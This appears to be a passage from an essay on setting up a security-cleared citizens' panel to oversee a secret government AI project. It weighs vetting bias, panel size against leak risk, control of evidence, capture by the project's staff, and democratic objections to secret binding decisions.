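The citizenship rule alone would exclude more than 20 million residents, although the project's decisions could affect them as much as anyone. The other grounds make vetting harder for immigrants with close family abroad, people in financial trouble, people with criminal records and recent drug users. Some would fail, and others would not volunteer because they expected to fail. People who distrust the government might refuse to let it examine their finances and friendships, even though their agreement would do more than most people's to reassure the public.

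The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting. A panel would require the same intrusive vetting but offer much less than a career, so it would probably lose a larger share of volunteers.

An invented example shows how refusals to take part and failed checks add up. Suppose that half the people drawn trust the government and half don't. Among those who trust it, 80 per cent agree to vetting and 90 per cent of these pass. Among the rest, 50 per cent agree and 70 per cent of these pass:

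share of the cleared group that trusts the government = (0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.70) ≈ 67 per cent

Organisers could restore the balance with a quota for trust in government, but the distrustful members would still be people who were willing to be investigated and had little in their past to worry an investigator. A quota for age has the same weakness. It can ensure that a quarter of the seats go to people under 30, but not that their debts, past drug use and number of relatives in China are typical for their age. Someone with family in China might think differently about an AI race with that country.

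Some groups also drop out of ordinary assemblies more than others. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting, and vetting would make the wait longer.

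Assos and colleagues offer a partial solution, a method that estimates each member's chance of dropping out and chooses the alternates most likely to keep the panel close to its quotas. Organisers could include the chance of failing vetting, but they would need to know how often different groups fail. The government blacked out the intelligence agencies' refusal rates before it released ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The method also assumes that people drop out independently. That is reasonable for illness, but if officials became stricter about foreign relatives, the panel could lose several similar members at once.

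### Using people who already have clearances

Choosing panel members by lottery from people who already hold clearances would avoid most of the delay. The Performance Accountability Council reports that accepting another office's vetting takes about two days within the Department of War. Members would still need permission to see the project's secrets.

The pool of people eligible for access to classified information is large. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 4,243,937 on 1 October 2019, including 1,384,060 eligible for top secret material. As of August 2022, ODNI had not released a later count, according to ClearanceJobs (2022). A recruitment site's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026) attributes to ODNI a total of 3.7 million at the end of the 2023 fiscal year. None of these numbers is very certain, since GAO checked 28 statistics on the cleared population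 at seven agencies in 2024 and found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete.

The pool is large but not representative. In the 2019 count, 51 per cent of those eligible for access to top secret material were government employees or military personnel and 36 per cent worked for contractors. Most of the rest also belonged to one of these groups, but their records did not say which. Organisers could exclude anyone with a connection to the AI project, but nearly everyone left would depend on the government for their income, directly or through a contract. An employee who voted to halt a project that the White House wanted might reasonably worry about being denied a promotion.

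Deeks's proposal goes further and uses only officials. She modelled it partly on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process that helped settle a dispute over the ride service UberX. Participants voted on each other's statements in Pol.is and redrafted them to win support from the other side. Professional facilitators then brought the parties together in person to produce an agreement for the legislature.

Deeks proposed a similar process for staff from the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence, justice, homeland security and state. Moderators would give the findings to senior policymakers. She argued that many views on classified AI are otherwise hard to gather, and that policymakers would hear from companies, allies and campaign groups anyway. She did not propose making the findings binding.

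A simple survey is quicker still. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, asking about advanced AI in military operations, cybersecurity, intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

| Design | Who could take part | Wait before the first secret briefing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly cleared citizens | Citizens who volunteer and pass vetting | About five to eight months | Vetting skews the sample |
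| Lottery among cleared people | About four million people, nearly all in government, the military or contracting | Days or weeks | Members' careers depend on the government |
| Deeks's consultation | National security officials | Days or weeks | The government judges itself |

Only the newly cleared citizens would form a citizens' panel in the usual sense. Deeks's consultation could still help them decide what to ask. If it showed that diplomats and CIA officers disagreed sharply about using AI for deception, the citizens would know to call witnesses from both groups.

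### How many members

Each extra member makes the panel more representative but adds someone who might leak. Suppose that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a secret at some point, independently of the others. For a panel of n members:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995^n

A small panel may leave out minorities. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and the draw is purely random, the chance that nobody from it gets a seat is 0.9^n. The results in per cent are:

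| Members | At least one leak | Nobody from the 10 per cent minority | At most one person from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| 24 | 11 | 8 | 29 |
| 50 | 22 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 39 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |

The last column matters because a single member of a minority may find it hard to hold out against everyone else. Organisers can use quotas to reserve seats for groups they think of in advance, so the figures mainly apply to traits nobody thought to balance, such as having worked in a nuclear plant or lost a job to AI. On these assumptions, 24 to 30 members looks like a reasonable compromise.

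The project's own staff are a much larger leak risk than the panel. If 2,000 people worked on the project and each had the same 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the expected number of leakers would be 10. A panel of 24 would raise that to 10.12. Officials who objected to the panel because of leaks would have to explain why citizens are much less trustworthy than engineers who passed the same vetting.

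One good objection to clearing citizens is that a leak from the panel could do more damage than a leak from an engineer. An engineer may know only one component, while panel members would need to understand the project's abilities, failures and plans together. The panel could limit the damage by giving the most sensitive details, such as how a cyberattack works, to two or three members, who would tell the others what those details imply.

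### Who controls the evidence

A clearance does not let panel members search the project's files. Staff would still choose which documents to show them, and members could not ask for a test report they had never heard of. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes how the difficulty of understanding AI adds to the secrecy that already surrounds national security decisions. Even a member with full access to a test log may not be able to tell whether the test was any good.

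Technical staff working for the panel could help with both problems. They would need clearances, the right to interview any employee in private and a complete index of the project's tests. They could then pick tests at random instead of relying on the project's selection. If 2 per cent of the test records contained a serious failure, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one of them. But the sample would miss any tests left out of the index, just as a sample of the searches the FBI counted would have missed the ones it didn't count.

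The panel should also hear from two advocates with the same access to documents, one arguing for the project's plans and one against. Defence lawyers do this job in trials over classified evidence. An advocate would notice gaps that a neutral adviser might miss, since finding them would be the advocate's whole job. Good candidates may be scarce, because people who have clearances and understand the most advanced systems often work for the project or hope to.

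These remedies would give more people access to secrets. Adding eight staff and two advocates would increase the group in the example from 24 to 34 people and raise the chance of at least one leak from 11 to about 16 per cent.

### Coming to think like insiders

Members might also gradually adopt the outlook of the people they oversee. The Belgian and Swiss assemblies grew more favourable to AI within a few days of meeting experts the organisers had chosen. Members of a cleared panel would spend a year with the project's staff and could discuss what they learned with almost no one else. They might come to like the staff, and would hear their worries about foreign rivals every week.

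Secrecy also makes it easy for members to dismiss outside critics, because they can always think that a critic would change her mind if she had read the files. Sometimes this is true, but the critic has no way to answer it.

Rotation would help, because newcomers could ask questions that the others had stopped asking, but more people would learn secrets. If half of a 24-member panel left each year, 72 people would have served after five years, and the chance of at least one leak would be about 30 per cent. Members who served for only a few months would also understand less and rely more on staff. A precaution with fewer drawbacks is to have members keep meeting outside critics throughout their term. Members could hear arguments based on public information, though they could not reply fully.

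### How closed doors change an argument

Meeting in private can improve a discussion. James Madison thought it had helped the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution. He argued that if delegates had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to defend their first opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes him alongside more recent work on the costs of an audience, including a 2004 article by the political theorist Simone Chambers.

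Chambers identified two benefits of arguing in public. Speakers have to look for the best reasons for their claims, which she called the Socratic effect, and for reasons that people with other interests could accept, which she called the democratic effect. But an audience also tempts them to make shallow or manipulative appeals ("plebiscitory" reason). Speakers behind closed doors are less tempted to do this, but they can rely on private reasons, which would persuade only their own group. Tian (2025) explains in *On Secrecy* that Chambers thought closed bodies could counter this by including people with varied views and interests.

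A cleared panel would probably gain less from privacy than a parliament would. Politicians play to the audience because they need votes, but people chosen by lot do not face re-election. Ordinary assemblies also hold many of their discussions at small tables without an audience, so their members can already change their minds without embarrassment. The panel would still face the danger of private reasons, because its members might all accept that "we must keep our lead" without anyone having to explain what the lead is for. Chambers's remedy for this depends on diversity, which vetting would reduce.

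Research on real institutions is mixed. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that expert advisers at central banks were less likely to express dissent when their discussions were public, because they had to consider their careers. On a panel of government employees, however, the people who could harm members' careers might be in the room or able to read the classified record, so meeting in private might not free members to disagree. Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union referred to their own interests more in public than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if publicity always made people argue for the common good.

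In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys accepts that an audience can harm a discussion but argues that the same harms can occur in private. Pitseys, who advised a party to Belgium's constitutional negotiations in 2010 and 2011, adds that negotiators should not be the ones to judge whether secrecy has improved their work. Members of a cleared panel might sincerely report that their discussions were excellent, but outsiders would have no way to check.

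The political theorist Jon Elster suggested writing constitutions with private committees for serious discussion and public sessions to test any deal. A cleared panel could likewise study the evidence in private and then debate the wording of its rules in public, using only unclassified facts. Organisers could delay the broadcast by a few minutes in case someone revealed a secret. Kogelmann (2021), in *Secret Government*, supports closed deliberation for legislators, but only with outside accountability and a special way of choosing who takes part.

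### Blind deference

Even if members deliberated well, everyone else would have to accept rules whose full reasons they could not read. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics binding power even when they meet in the open. She argues that people in a democracy should be able to endorse the laws they live under, and that binding mini-publics require "blind deference" instead. She doesn't think choosing members by lottery solves this. The review *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* summarises her view that the "rule of the randomly selected" bypasses the public it is meant to represent.

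Deliberation can make the problem worse. Lafont (2017) notes that supporters value mini-publics because they turn uninformed opinion into considered opinion. But the more members learn and change their minds, the less they may resemble the rest of the public. When an assembly is open, outsiders can at least follow the argument and perhaps come to agree. If the panel were cleared, they would see that members had changed their minds but not the classified facts that persuaded them.

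Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. If these words have their ordinary meanings, a panel of cleared citizens with binding power would involve all three, because people outside it could not control the decision, think through the reasons for it or learn the facts behind it.

Defenders of mini-publics reply that Lafont sets the standard too high. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that full endorsement is unattainable if it means anything like complete consensus, and that people can reasonably take account of others' judgement in many ways without following it blindly. For example, a patient who cannot assess an operation can still ask about the surgeon's record and get a second opinion. But the public could not examine a cleared panel's record until the government declassified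 its work, perhaps decades later, and only another cleared person could give a second opinion.

Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, propose "semi-blind deference", in which a panel's recommendations serve as trustworthy signals for some citizens. They accept much of Lafont's criticism but doubt that mini-publics can do much to stimulate public debate in polarised societies. Their idea would suit a secret panel better than Goodin's would, because people can respond to a signal without knowing all the reasons behind it if they have grounds to trust its sender.

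Another reply is to give elected politicians a say. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about government by lottery, suggests pairing a chamber of randomly selected citizens with an elected one, so that the public can scrutinise the citizens' proposals before they become law. For a secret project, the elected members would have to see the same evidence as the panel. Most voters would still have to defer to those members, but could vote them out.

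Lafont still supports using mini-publics to challenge the majority, as the passages from her book in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) show. If an informed panel disagrees with the wider public, a minority that agrees with the panel gains a powerful argument. Secrecy would damage this use as well, because campaigners could not quote a report they were not allowed to read. Making a cleared panel advisory would therefore remove the objection to its power but not restore the public debate that Lafont wants.

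### What the panel could publish

The panel could publish a report so that the public has to take less of its work on trust. The report could contain every rule, the votes for and against, and as much of the reasoning as an independent judge thought safe to release. It could also include how many documents the panel requested and how many the project refused. Members who disagreed could publish dissents under the same conditions, so outsiders would know that the panel had considered an objection even if the details stayed secret.

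Deletions from a dissent might attract attention. If a member wrote a page about one test and the judge removed all of it, foreign analysts would know to look for that test. To avoid this, every member could publicly answer a fixed set of questions at the end of each term, such as "Did you see everything you asked for?" and "Did the project break any of the panel's rules?" The government would have to agree in advance to publish the answers, whatever they were, but could keep the supporting evidence secret.

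Organisers could also show how members with different initial views of the project voted. Suppose that 12 of the 24 distrusted the project in a confidential survey before their first secret briefing, and that 10 of those 12 later voted to let it deploy a system. A citizen who shares their distrust would learn more from this than from the overall vote of 20 to four. But those members might have changed their minds because the evidence was good, or because they had spent a year with the project's staff. The vote would be more convincing if newly drawn members who had heard the opposing advocate, but did not yet know the staff, reached the same conclusion.
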